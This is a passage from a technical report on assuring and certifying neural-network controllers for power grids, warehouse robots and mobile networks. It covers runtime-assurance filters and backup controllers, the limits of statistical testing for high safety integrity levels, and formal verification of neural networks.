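| Installed version | Its commands differ from those of the trained network by at most 0.05 kilovars |
| Monitoring | The inverter stores the model version, readings and commands, and reports when conditions leave the operating domain |

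The sensitivity limit comes from the earlier example of inverters that overcorrect together. If each correction also shifts every neighbour's voltage by 80% as much, n inverters are stable only if each one corrects less than

2 / (1 + 0.8(n − 1))

volts per volt of deviation. For ten inverters, this is about 0.24. On a line with a reactance of 0.1 ohms, one kilovar changes the voltage by about 0.43 volts, so the limit is roughly 0.56 kilovars per volt. A target of 0.5 leaves a small margin. With twelve inverters, the limit would fall to about 0.47, and a controller that met its target could make the voltage oscillate. The number of inverters therefore has to be part of the operating domain, although no inverter can measure it.

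When engineers divide the data into training and test sets, it is safer to keep all the records of an outage in the same set. One reading every five minutes gives 105,120 records a year, but a two-hour line outage contributes only 24 of them. If engineers divide the records at random, some of the 24 will probably end up in each set. The trained network could then do well on the test without being able to handle a different outage.

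The training answers can be wrong too. If the optimiser uses an incorrect value for the line's reactance, the network can reproduce the optimiser's solutions perfectly and still output bad set-points. The test error would not reveal this mistake, so the engineers also need to compare the results with voltages measured on the real feeder.

EASA expects a numerical bound on how well the network will perform on new inputs. Suppose engineers test 10,000 independent situations, drawn at random from those expected in service, and find no violations. They can then be 99% confident that fewer than 0.046% of situations lead to a violation. With one command every five minutes, that could still mean up to 48 violations a year. The relay may handle these, but the test is far too weak to show that the network alone keeps the feeder safe.

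The last step is to convert the trained network and install it on the inverter's chip. The utility has to show that the conversion does not degrade the network's behaviour, then repeat part of the analysis if the chip or its software changes. An aircraft maker can often choose one computer for a whole model range, but a feeder may have inverters from many manufacturers, so the same network could need several assessments.

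### Where no single manufacturer is in charge

An aircraft maker decides which equipment goes into the aircraft and analyses how the parts work together. On a feeder, customers buy the inverters, manufacturers update the software and the utility runs the lines. A manufacturer can guarantee a sensitivity limit, but only the utility is likely to know when another inverter is connected. The utility could take on the aircraft maker's role by setting connection requirements, keeping a register of inverters and model versions, and approving updates.

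Rare disturbances are harder to deal with. Before the Iberian blackout, no archive of European blackouts contained a similar example to train on. Engineers could simulate such events, but investigators could not explain some of the disconnections even after the blackout, so a simulator based on the same incomplete knowledge might leave out the behaviour that matters most.

The utility could instead exclude major disturbances from the operating domain and make each inverter return to its droop curve when a disturbance begins. Thousands of inverters might then switch at the same moment, whereas in an aircraft a pilot can take over from a system that has reached its limits. If 1,000 inverters each absorb two kilovars under the network's control but only one under the droop curve, the grid suddenly loses one megavar of absorption, which would raise the voltage further during an over-voltage.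 The utility therefore has to test the simultaneous switch and probably make it gradual.

A mobile operator has more control because it decides which apps run on its network. But the operating conditions for each app include the behaviour of the others. If five apps each have four new releases a year, testing every release with each of the other four apps takes 80 tests, not counting tests of three apps together. The operator could reduce this work by preventing apps from changing the same settings or by updating them together.

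The proposals fit warehouses most easily, because one company usually controls the building and can specify the lighting, the floor markings and who may enter. It can also stop the robots when conditions fall outside the tested range, and the usual result is a delay. The road documents already cover driverless lorries, but a lorry meets roadworks and other drivers that its manufacturer does not control.

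EASA's approach to AI tools would transfer to all three sectors with little change. A tool may need no special qualification if people or other software fully and independently verify its output. If an organisation relies on the output without such a check, the tool needs assurance in proportion to the risk. For example, a grid operator could use a conventional power-flow calculation to check every voltage set-point that a program recommends before applying it. The calculation would need its own source of data, because if both programs used data that wrongly showed a disconnected line as in service, a dangerous command could pass the check.

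## Can a conventional safeguard carry the safety claim?

A conventional safeguard can carry most of the safety claim for a learned controller if the equipment has a safe state the safeguard can always reach in time. A warehouse robot usually has one, because it can stop. A power grid or an emergency-call network can't shut down without causing the loss the safeguard should prevent. The learned controller still matters for safety, because its behaviour determines how often the safeguard has to act.

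In the usual arrangement, called runtime assurance, engineers treat the learned controller as untrusted, put a simpler component between it and the equipment, and certify that component. Its code can be short enough for an assessor to check line by line. ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends a robust architecture rather than only improving the AI.

### Backup controllers and filters

The classic design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on critical systems. On the feeder, the trained network would be the high-performance controller and the droop curve would be the safe one.

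The monitor has to switch to the backup controller early enough to keep the system safe. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so a monitor that waits until a shelf is 1 metre away switches too late to prevent a collision. Engineers therefore calculate a region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup controller is certain to bring the system back to safety. If their estimate of this region is too cautious, the monitor will take over when it doesn't need to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces this problem for mobile robots by choosing between several backup controllers and recalculating the region as conditions change.

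A filter leaves the learned controller in charge but adjusts its commands. For a learned command u_L, it looks for the nearest permitted command u:

minimise (u − u_L)² subject to the safety limits

For equipment with momentum, the limits have to apply before the danger is close. A common method is a control barrier function, a measure h of the remaining distance to the limit. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

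dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant, so h can shrink only slowly when it is small. With α at 0.5 per second, the robot may approach the shelf at 2 metres per second from 4 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away.

Filters interfere less than a full switch, but Jäger and colleagues note that they can cause chattering, or rapid changes back and forth. Switching too often has the same effect. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes one remedy, a latched design in which the backup, once it takes over, stays in control until the system meets set conditions.

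### A filter on the feeder

Suppose that the voltage at an inverter, as a multiple of its nominal value, is

v = 1.04 + 0.02q

where q is the inverter's reactive power as a share of its maximum, positive for injection and negative for absorption. The upper limit is 1.05, or 241.5 volts. The trained network commands q = 0.8, perhaps because the voltage further along the line is low, or perhaps by mistake. This would push the voltage to 1.056. The largest value that respects the limit is q = 0.5, so the filter returns 0.5.

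The result depends on the voltage's sensitivity to reactive power, which is set at 0.02 in the filter. If the true sensitivity is 0.03, because the line is longer than the utility's records show, the filtered command still takes the voltage to 1.055. The fault is in the filter's process model, since the filter's program has no error and the network's command was not unusual.

| Command | q | Voltage if the sensitivity is 0.02 | Voltage if it is 0.03 |
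|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, without a filter | 0.8 | 1.056 | 1.064 |
| Filtered | 0.5 | 1.050 | 1.055 |
| Filtered with a safety margin | 0.33 | 1.047 | 1.050 |
| Droop-curve backup (illustrative) | −0.4 | 1.032 | 1.028 |

A filter that changes commands as little as possible tends to leave the system right at its limit, where any error in the model becomes a violation. The droop curve keeps the system well inside the limit with either sensitivity. But a monitor that used the wrong sensitivity would also accept a learned command of 0.5 and never switch to the droop curve. Engineers can instead design the filter for the highest plausible sensitivity, but this sacrifices some performance whenever the true value is lower.

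The filter could also use the measured voltage to correct its output. If it re-estimates after each step what the voltage would be without reactive power, but keeps the wrong sensitivity, the voltage goes 1.055, 1.048, 1.051, 1.049 and settles at 1.05, breaking the limit twice on the way. If the true sensitivity were more than double the assumed one, the corrections would grow and the safeguard would make the voltage oscillate.

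*Optimal Voltage Control Using Online Exponential Barrier Method* (2025) reports a similar problem in tests with inaccurate network models. An established method exceeded the voltage limit before settling, peaking at 12.68 kilovolts. The proposed method, which penalises voltages more steeply as they near the limit, stayed within the limit and brought the highest voltage to 12.59 kilovolts. Calculating the commands directly from one of the inaccurate models gave 12.39 kilovolts, which was safe but more cautious than necessary.

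Neighbouring inverters create another problem. Suppose two inverters have identical filters with the correct sensitivity of 0.02, and each also affects the other's voltage by 80% as much. Each filter permits q = 0.5 on the assumption that the other inverter does nothing. Together they raise the voltage to

1.04 + 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.016 = 1.058

which is worse than the single unfiltered command. To stay within the limit, they have to share the available room, at about q = 0.28 each. Someone has to set that share and change it when a third inverter arrives.

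### How often the safeguard has to act

Even with a perfect filter for the inverter's commands, the relay would still be needed, because over-voltages have other causes. The neural network's behaviour affects how many over-voltages occur, so it can be at usage level C even when it is not part of the protection system.

Suppose the utility can tolerate 0.0005 over-voltages a year that the relay fails to stop, or one in 2,000 years. The relay's permitted probability of failure is

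tolerable rate / demand rate

At 0.1 demands a year, the allowed probability of failure on demand is 0.0005 / 0.1 = 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. At one demand a year, it is 0.0005, which requires SIL 3. At ten demands a year, the hourly measure applies, and the target is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which also requires SIL 3.

A retrained network could therefore make a SIL 2 relay inadequate even if the relay itself hasn't changed. If the utility relies on a rate of 0.1 demands a year, it needs evidence that the network causes no more than one demand in ten years. A version that runs on a single feeder for six months before being replaced can't provide that evidence.

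A filter usually has to act far more often than a relay. If the network issues a command every five minutes and 1% of them are unsafe, the filter has to correct about 1,050 commands a year, so its designers have to meet a target for failures per hour.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) shows that how often a shield blocks actions can depend heavily on the learned controller. In simulations of a small grid with a line out of service, the shield checked each action with a one-step forecast and blocked any that was forecast to overload a line. When a network chose detailed grid actions directly, the shield blocked 23.6 actions per run, about one step in seven. When a second network chose from a short list of broad changes to the grid's layout, the shield blocked 0.25 actions per run, or one step in 800.

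These figures need confirmation, because the paper is unfinished and still contains an instruction to insert its charts. Its results on a larger grid are also less favourable to the shield, because an unshielded network survived every run and had slightly lower peak loading than a shielded version.

Overriding a network's commands with a filter can also change how the network behaves afterwards. In *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), a collision shield makes simulated robots wait when their next moves would conflict. The shield often improves the results, but an override can lead to situations unlike those in training, where the network may choose worse moves. Engineers therefore can't assume that the rate of unsafe commands they measure without a filter will stay the same once they add one.

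### A hazard analysis of a filtered neural network

Hobbs and colleagues describe their work as the first application of STPA to a neural-network controller with runtime assurance. They analysed a hypothetical flight test in which a network trained by reinforcement learning flies a wingman aircraft into formation behind a lead aircraft flown by a human. A filter adjusts the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the permitted airspace. A separate monitor hands control to a safety pilot if speed, angle of attack or other measurements leave a restricted range. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

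The analysis produced requirements for the filter as well as the network. In avoiding a collision, the filter must not break the aircraft or make the pilot black out. It must act only when necessary. If it fails to produce a safe command, it must send an error signal that automatically gives control to the pilot. The feeder's filter needs similar requirements, since a correction that prevents over-voltage could cause under-voltage elsewhere.

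The team also used STPA to find gaps in the design. They added signals that show the crew what the network is doing and which controller is in charge, and signals that let the crew change the filter's settings. They also found that someone could enter a new airspace boundary when the aircraft was already too close to it to turn away. They decided the software should check a new boundary before passing it to the filter, and the boundary should change only while the pilot is flying. A utility that lowers a voltage limit remotely could create the same problem.

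The network learns to respect four "soft" constraints, such as staying out of the lead aircraft's wake, but the filter does not enforce them. The pilot has to know that the filter does not cover these dangers, because otherwise an active filter could give false reassurance.

In the diagram, the network, the filter, the monitor and the crew all receive the same position reports. This is another weakness that matters for infrastructure. A wrong position could mislead the filter as well as the network, even though the filter is a separate program. Hobbs and colleagues respond with checks on whether each reading is reasonable and a contingency plan for when it is not.

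*Towards Safety and Security Testing of Cyberphysical Power Systems by Shape Validation* (2025) describes a failure in Europe's grid in January 2019. A frequency controller used three measurements that its operators thought were independent, but two passed through the same substation. When a telecoms line failed, the measurements froze, and the resulting frequency deviation led the French operator to disconnect about 1.7 gigawatts of industrial load.

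The flight-test analysis has no comparison with another method and no results from a real flight. It also does not specify how many unsafe commands the filter may miss or how many safe ones it may change. An assessor would need both numbers before accepting the filter as a safety function.

### Results from grids, radio networks and robot fleets

Recent work has made filters more practical, mostly by giving up some of the certainty they offered. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) start from an ideal filter that keeps a grid's frequency within limits after a sudden loss of supply or demand, but would need a central computer and a model of the whole grid. They replace it with a small filter in each inverter that uses only local estimates of the frequency and its rate of change. They prove a bound on how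 far the result can depart from the ideal, accounting for estimation errors, changing load and the filter's response time. They tested the filters in a detailed simulation of a 39-bus grid.

A bound like this is more useful to an engineer than a guarantee that holds only with perfect measurements. For example, if the frequency could fall 0.05 hertz below a limit of 49.5, the engineer could set the filter to 49.55. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) lists open questions, including whether such filters stay stable alongside other devices on the grid.

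Some filters are partly learned themselves. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025), a trained model predicts the voltage at every point of a network, and the filter uses that model to make the smallest adjustment that keeps the voltages within limits. This suits utilities that lack an accurate map of their lines, but they then have to justify the filter's trained model too. Under TR 5469, a monitor can use AI, but engineers should consider how independent it is from the system it monitors.

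*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) uses a learned model in a filter for mobile networks. The controller divides radio capacity between video, voice and virtual-reality gaming. If the model predicts too long a delay for the gamers, the filter switches to the nearest division that the model predicts will be fast enough. In simulation, this cut violations of the delay limit by up to 93% compared with other learned controllers, so at best about 7% remained.

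The model's typical error was 4.42 milliseconds, while the delay limit was 10 milliseconds in some tests and 5 in others. The filter did worse after the limit changed, as expected when the error is almost as large as the limit. Nagib and colleagues report that a perfect model would have performed very similarly, but they do not show the data. If so, better predictions would not remove most of the remaining violations. Some may have occurred when no division of the capacity could satisfy everyone.

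For warehouses, *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) describes tests of learned filters on three types of real robot among pedestrians and obstacles. The robots kept a minimum distance in nearly all scenarios. That is a good result for navigation, but it is not reliable enough for the filters to be the only protection against hitting a person, so the robots would still need a conventional safety scanner.

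In a fleet, one robot's safety constraints can conflict with each other. A robot in an aisle may have to move left to avoid one neighbour and right to avoid another. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025), Choi, Aloor and colleagues note that traditional methods give rigorous guarantees only when a few robots interact. They train the robots to avoid situations where more than two robots interact at once, and a filter handles the remaining conflicts. This reduced conflicts with little loss of efficiency, but it makes the filter depend on the supposedly untrusted network to keep difficult situations rare.

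Telecoms networks have the same problem with control apps. According to Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, existing safeguards in Open RAN mostly follow rules that suppress some actions or undo a change after performance has fallen, and no common mechanism checks whether decisions that are acceptable separately remain acceptable together. They propose storing each decision with its assumptions, so that the network can recheck it when they change. For example, an energy-saving app may switch off a cell because its neighbour has spare capacity. If another app then uses that capacity, the network would recheck the decision to switch off the cell. The proposal is an initial design and has no experimental results yet.

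### Systems that cannot simply stop

All of these designs need a safe state they can switch to. TR 5469 gives switching off the power as one possible backup action, and says the monitor should ensure that a safe state remains reachable.

Stopping works well for a single robot, but it can disrupt a fleet. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) reports that European standards require an emergency stop on every driverless industrial truck, and that in practice one fallen object can halt the whole fleet. The paper proposes closing off a small "dead zone" around the problem instead. Robots already inside stay there because they may be faulty. Those far enough away drive anticlockwise around the zone, and the others stop when they enter it.

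Ogorelysheva and colleagues prove that the rerouted robots will not collide and that their delays have an upper limit, provided the robots were far enough apart beforehand. The proof uses a simplified model of a warehouse in which every robot moves one square at a time and communication takes no time. The dead zone supplements the emergency stop, which remains available if the model turns out to be wrong.

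A feeder has no equivalent of the emergency stop. Suppose strong sun would push the voltage to 1.08 without correction. Full absorption, q = −1, brings it down only to 1.06, so no permitted command exists. The filter can choose full absorption as the least bad option, but it can't keep the voltage within limits. Disconnecting the solar panels would lower the voltage, but disconnecting thousands at once can endanger the whole grid, as disconnections did in the Iberian blackout.

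The shielded network in Malik's small grid may have had the same difficulty. Its peak line loading averaged 1.14 in the tests with a line out of service, although the shield was supposed to enforce a limit of 1. When the shield rejected an action, it did nothing instead, which can also overload a line after an outage. A shield that can only block actions can't relieve an overload when that takes an active change to the grid. Malik doesn't explain the 1.14 figure.

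A backup can also run out of energy. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* asks how designers can guarantee that a filter always has a permitted command when devices have limited power and energy. If a filter requires an extra 5 kilowatts from a battery that holds 1 kilowatt-hour, the battery is empty after 12 minutes, and the grid needs another source before then.

In a mobile network, the right fallback depends on which part has failed. If an app starts adjusting the antennas badly, the masts should return to fixed settings and keep transmitting, because people may need to make emergency calls. If the core network has failed, the masts should stop transmitting so that phones can search for another operator. Some of Optus's masts failed to stop. A safeguard that always switches the masts off, or always keeps them on, would therefore be dangerous in one of these cases.

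When a system has no single safe state, engineers have to define an acceptable reduced service. They might specify which cells always stay on, how quickly inverters may change over to their droop curves, and how long the reduced service can last. To support the safety claim, they then have to show that the fallback can run the system, which is much harder than showing that a relay can open a switch.

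### Operators as a safeguard

Many designs rely on a person as the last safeguard. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other US and foreign agencies, recommends limiting how much AI actively controls industrial equipment without a human in the loop. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

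The guidance contains no measured response times, but the British and Iberian power cuts show how little time operators may have. The first large losses took about a second in Britain, and the Iberian grid separated from neighbouring grids within half a minute. No operator could have understood the problem and reconnected enough equipment by hand in that time. With cooling systems, a person has a better chance of stepping in when temperatures rise over minutes.

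Approving every command in advance is impractical too, since 1,000 inverters would need more than three approvals a second. If the utility showed the operator only suspicious commands, most would be false alarms. Suppose 10 of the 105,120 commands to one inverter in a year are unsafe. If a monitor flags all ten, along with 0.1% of the safe ones, the operator sees about 115 alarms, and only 9% are real. CISA lists alarm errors as a source of distraction and further human mistakes.

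Operators may also come to rely on the learned controller. CISA warns that they can miss safety information that the AI has missed, and lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. A better controller can make the loss of skills worse, because it gives operators fewer chances to practise. The agencies present these as known risks and don't measure how common they are.

The flight test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed offers unusually good conditions for a human safeguard. A trained pilot watches one aircraft in daylight and clear weather, and the restricted flight range leaves room to recover. Even so, the researchers list distraction, overload and disorientation among the possible causes of an accident. A control-room operator responsible for a whole region has a much harder job.

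Conventional automation should therefore handle the first seconds or minutes, and the operator should make the decisions that allow time to think. One such decision is when to let the learned controller resume, which required a person to flip a switch in the Trane experiments. CISA recommends keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors. A utility could also schedule regular days without the learned controller, so that operators stay in practice and would probably discover a broken backup on an ordinary day.

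## How much can testing and proof show?

Tests can show that a learned controller fails rarely enough to meet a modest safety target, but showing that it meets the strictest targets would take thousands of years of running without a failure. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a given range, but it applies to a model of the equipment, not the equipment itself. Retraining the controller weakens the test evidence and invalidates the proof.

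### How many failure-free tests are enough?

Suppose a controller gives an unsafe command with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a run of n passes is good evidence that the true probability is lower than p. Statisticians call this 95% confidence, and it requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this gives 299 tests. Twenty passes in 20 tests only rule out failure probabilities above 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. Senczyszyn and colleagues' simulated drone avoided a tree in all 20 runs in still air, but it could fail as often as about one flight in seven.

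For a controller that works continuously, hours replace tests. At a rate of λ dangerous failures per hour, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% at

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Demonstrating a failure rate below one in ten million hours therefore takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or some 3,400 years. The table applies both formulas to the upper limit of each SIL band.

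| SIL | Low demand: successes in a row | Continuous: failure-free running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 34 years |
| 2 | 299 | 340 years |
| 3 | 2,995 | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 29,956 | 34,000 years |

The Chinese cooling trial had no temperature violations in just over 2,000 hours, which is compatible with a true rate of about 13 a year.

These figures assume that no test fails. If one does, showing a failure probability below 1% takes 473 tests instead of 299. If engineers retrain the controller in response, the count restarts at zero because the retrained controller is a new one.

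IEC 61508 recommends this kind of statistical testing, and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, the standard also acknowledges that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### The case against relying on tests

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes the classic argument about the limits of testing. It considers a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single test unit would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing, and 10,000 units running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce a first failure.

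They also checked whether finding and fixing bugs would be a faster way to reach the target. In one experimental program, fixes cut the probability of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show up.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no other knowledge should expect from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is

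t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A voltage controller that has run perfectly for a year would have only an even chance of running perfectly for a second. A supplier's good record adds only limited assurance. If all ten of a company's earlier controllers met their targets, the same reasoning still gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) of missing its target.

This doesn't rule out extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were from years of service with many copies, and a regulator has to decide before installation.

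Infrastructure targets can also be much easier to meet than those for aircraft. A utility with 100 identical inverters would collect the 34 years of operation needed for SIL 1 in about four months. But those hours may not be independent. If all 100 inverters are in the same town, a heatwave tests them all in nearly the same way, and may be closer to one test than to 100. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which even small departures from independence significantly affected the conclusions.

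### Can earlier evidence shorten the tests?

The main reply to these arguments is that engineers usually know something about a controller before they test it. They may have proofs, simulations or experience with similar designs. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use that knowledge without overstating it. The assessor states a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the controller meets its design target", and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief.

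*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to driverless cars. With no failures in the tests, the required distance is roughly

n ≈ ln(O₁ / O₀) / (p − ε)

where p is the failure rate the company wants to rule out, ε is the stricter design target, O₀ is the odds that the car meets the target before testing, and O₁ is the odds required afterwards. The claim is that the car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, and the design target is a rate 100 times lower. The classical method needs 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 90% confident in the design needs 69 million, but one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

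The saving is limited. With the same 90% confidence and a design target 100 times stricter than the claim, showing a failure rate below one in ten million hours would still take about 7.5 million hours of testing, or 860 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe an even harder case, in which an assessor can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that the program will probably run for a million without failing. The assessor essentially has to believe this beforehand. The safety claim then depends on whatever justified that belief, and the tests add little.

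That may be acceptable if the belief has a good basis, such as a simple conventional safeguard that engineers have checked completely. A belief based on a supplier's general reputation would be much harder to defend.

Another response is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that a new aircraft type doesn't need evidence for its whole service life on the first day. Modest testing can justify flying a small fleet for six months, and a perfect record over that period can help justify flying a larger fleet for the next six. A utility could do the same with inverters, as long as it keeps using the same version of the neural network.

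### Random output, new conditions and retraining

People sometimes argue that statistics of this kind can't apply to a controller that chooses its commands partly at random. In fact they apply just as well. The failure probability is an average over situations:

p = Σ P(x)·r(x)

Here P(x) is how often situation x occurs, and r(x) is the probability of an unsafe command in that situation. If the controller always gives the same command in the same situation, r(x) is either 0 or 1. Butler and Finelli explain that such a program still appears to fail at random, because its inputs from the outside world are unpredictable. If the controller's own output is random, r(x) can be anything between 0 and 1, but p is still a single number.

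Suppose a repeatable controller always fails in 1% of situations and never in the rest, while a randomised one fails 1% of the time in every situation. Both have a 5% chance of passing 299 random tests. The difference matters only when engineers test a particular case, such as 250 volts with a late reading. If the repeatable controller passes once in that case, it will always pass, but the randomised one has to be tested many times, with the same random settings as in service.

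Distribution shift is a more serious problem because it changes P(x), the probability of encountering each situation. Suppose a voltage controller fails in 0.01% of ordinary situations and in 5% of situations with a line out of service. If 0.1% of the tests include an outage, the overall failure probability is about 0.015%. In a stormy season when a line is out 5% of the time, it rises to about 0.26%, roughly 17 times as high, even though the controller hasn't changed.

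Retraining changes r(x), possibly in every situation at once. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) warns that adding more observations of common cases can push a model away from rare but real behaviour. A year of extra data from mild days could therefore improve a controller's average results but make it worse during an outage.

Evidence collected before a change can still be partly useful afterwards. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. In their example, a driverless car moves from winter to summer conditions, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor is still unsure whether summer is more dangerous.

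That example keeps the software the same, and the researchers leave updates to future work. The method could extend to a retrained controller only if the assessor had good reason to believe the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see the same difficulty in ordinary bug fixes, because there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

How much testing can show also depends on how detailed the records are. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that decides whether to override a driverless car. If the log records that the monitor was wrong but not whether it missed a danger or braked unnecessarily, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even with cautious statistics.

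Overrides also make it harder to tell whether the original command was unsafe. If a car brakes and no crash follows, we can't tell from the outcome whether braking was necessary. The same applies to a voltage controller whose commands are filtered, so a utility that wants to count the controller's unsafe commands has to store the original commands and work out afterwards what they would have done.

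### Faster tests in simulation

A controller that issues a command every five minutes will issue only 360 million in 30 million hours. If a computer can simulate and check each command in a millisecond, the test takes about 100 hours instead of 3,400 years. Butler and Finelli accept that such testing can reach very strict targets for slow systems, but warn that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

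The result is then a failure rate in the simulator. It applies to the real feeder only if each situation occurs as often there as in the simulation and the simulated equipment reacts as the real equipment would.

Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE, is a common benchmark for learned grid control. At each step, usually five simulated minutes, a program can switch lines, rearrange the connections in a substation or change generator output. Researchers compare programs by how long they keep the simulated grid running and at what cost. Learned programs can do well in these tests, as Malik's unshielded network did.

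But Grid2Op calculates a steady flow of power at each step and leaves out the seconds in between. The last half-minute before the Iberian grid separated from its neighbours would fall between two steps, and so would the oscillation at Hornsea. By default, the controller also gets accurate, up-to-date measurements, so the benchmark doesn't test how it handles late readings. A controller could therefore rank first and still be unsafe in ways the benchmark cannot detect.

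Benchmark designers often pick difficult scenarios because easy ones don't separate good programs from bad. This makes sense for a competition, but it means that the share of runs a program fails is not an estimate of its failure rate in service.

A simulation is more convincing when it finds a failure than when it finds none. A simulated collapse gives engineers a specific case to investigate, but a thousand successful runs may all omit the same real-world effect.

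### What does a proof about a neural network prove?

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof that covers every input in a chosen range. Take a tiny network with two neurons that sets an inverter's absorption, in kilovars, from the voltage v:

absorption = max(0, v − 240) − max(0, v − 244)

Engineers want to prove that between 240 and 250 volts the absorption never exceeds 5 kilovars and never becomes negative. The crudest method calculates the range of each neuron separately. The first neuron ranges from 0 to 10 and the second from 0 to 6, so the method can only show that their difference, which is the absorption, lies between −6 and 10. That range is too wide to prove either limit, because the method ignores that both neurons receive the same voltage.

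Splitting the range solves this problem. Between 240 and 244 volts, the second neuron gives zero, so the absorption is between 0 and 4. Above 244 volts, both neurons are active and the formula simplifies to 4. Together, the two parts prove the claim for every voltage in the range, including those nobody tested.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a leading tool that does this for much larger networks. It bounds the network's output between linear functions, which give tighter limits than separate ranges do. Where the result is unclear, it keeps splitting the inputs into smaller pieces, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these at a time. The tool reports that a property holds, that it fails, or that the answer is unknown, for instance because time ran out.

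A proof about the network alone shows only which commands it can give. To show that the voltage stays within limits, engineers have to include the feeder. If x is the state of the feeder, π(x) the network's command and f the equation for how the feeder responds, the verifier analyses the combined function

x_next = f(x, π(x))

The earlier example of the feeder with late readings shows how this works. With a correction factor of 0.8, the voltage at each step is 255 − 0.8 × (V_last − 230). If the last voltage was between 236 and 252, the next one is between 237.4 and 250.2. This is inside the original range, so the voltage will stay between 236 and 252 at every later step.

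The proof can also include disturbances. If the sun makes the uncorrected voltage vary by up to 1 volt either side of 255, the next voltage is between 236.4 and 251.2, and the proof still holds. With a variation of 2 volts, the range becomes 235.4 to 252.2 and the proof fails. Li and colleagues treat disturbances similarly, as extra inputs within fixed limits. They also verify that an energy-like quantity falls at each step, which proves that the system settles down as well as staying in bounds.

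The proof then depends on f being accurate. If the utility has the wrong reactance for a line, the proof is correct but applies to a different feeder. Littlewood and Strigini made this objection to proofs about conventional software in 1993, and it holds equally for neural networks. They thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. A one-input voltage controller now seems a good candidate, at least for proofs that its commands stay within limits.

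Rounding creates a smaller gap. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run with limited precision. When an output is extremely close to a limit, the verdict can depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers judged such cases with one fixed software version, which makes the competition fair but doesn't show what would happen on another chip. Engineers can mostly avoid the problem by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

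The competition's scoring also reflects how much a false proof matters. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" scored zero.

### Worst-case guarantees for power networks

Research on power systems has concentrated on neural networks that imitate an optimiser to set generator output across a whole grid. In 2020, Andreas Venzke, Spyros Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues calculated the worst violation of grid limits that such a network could cause. They rewrote the network as an optimisation problem with an on-off variable for each neuron. This method gives exact answers, but each added neuron doubles the number of possible on-off combinations, so it works only for moderately sized networks and mostly for simplified grid models.

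*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) calculates guaranteed limits on all the main violations for a 793-bus system, using the full alternating-current equations. This appears to be the largest system for which anyone has done so. The method uses the tool that Li and colleagues describe and also penalises the worst case during training.

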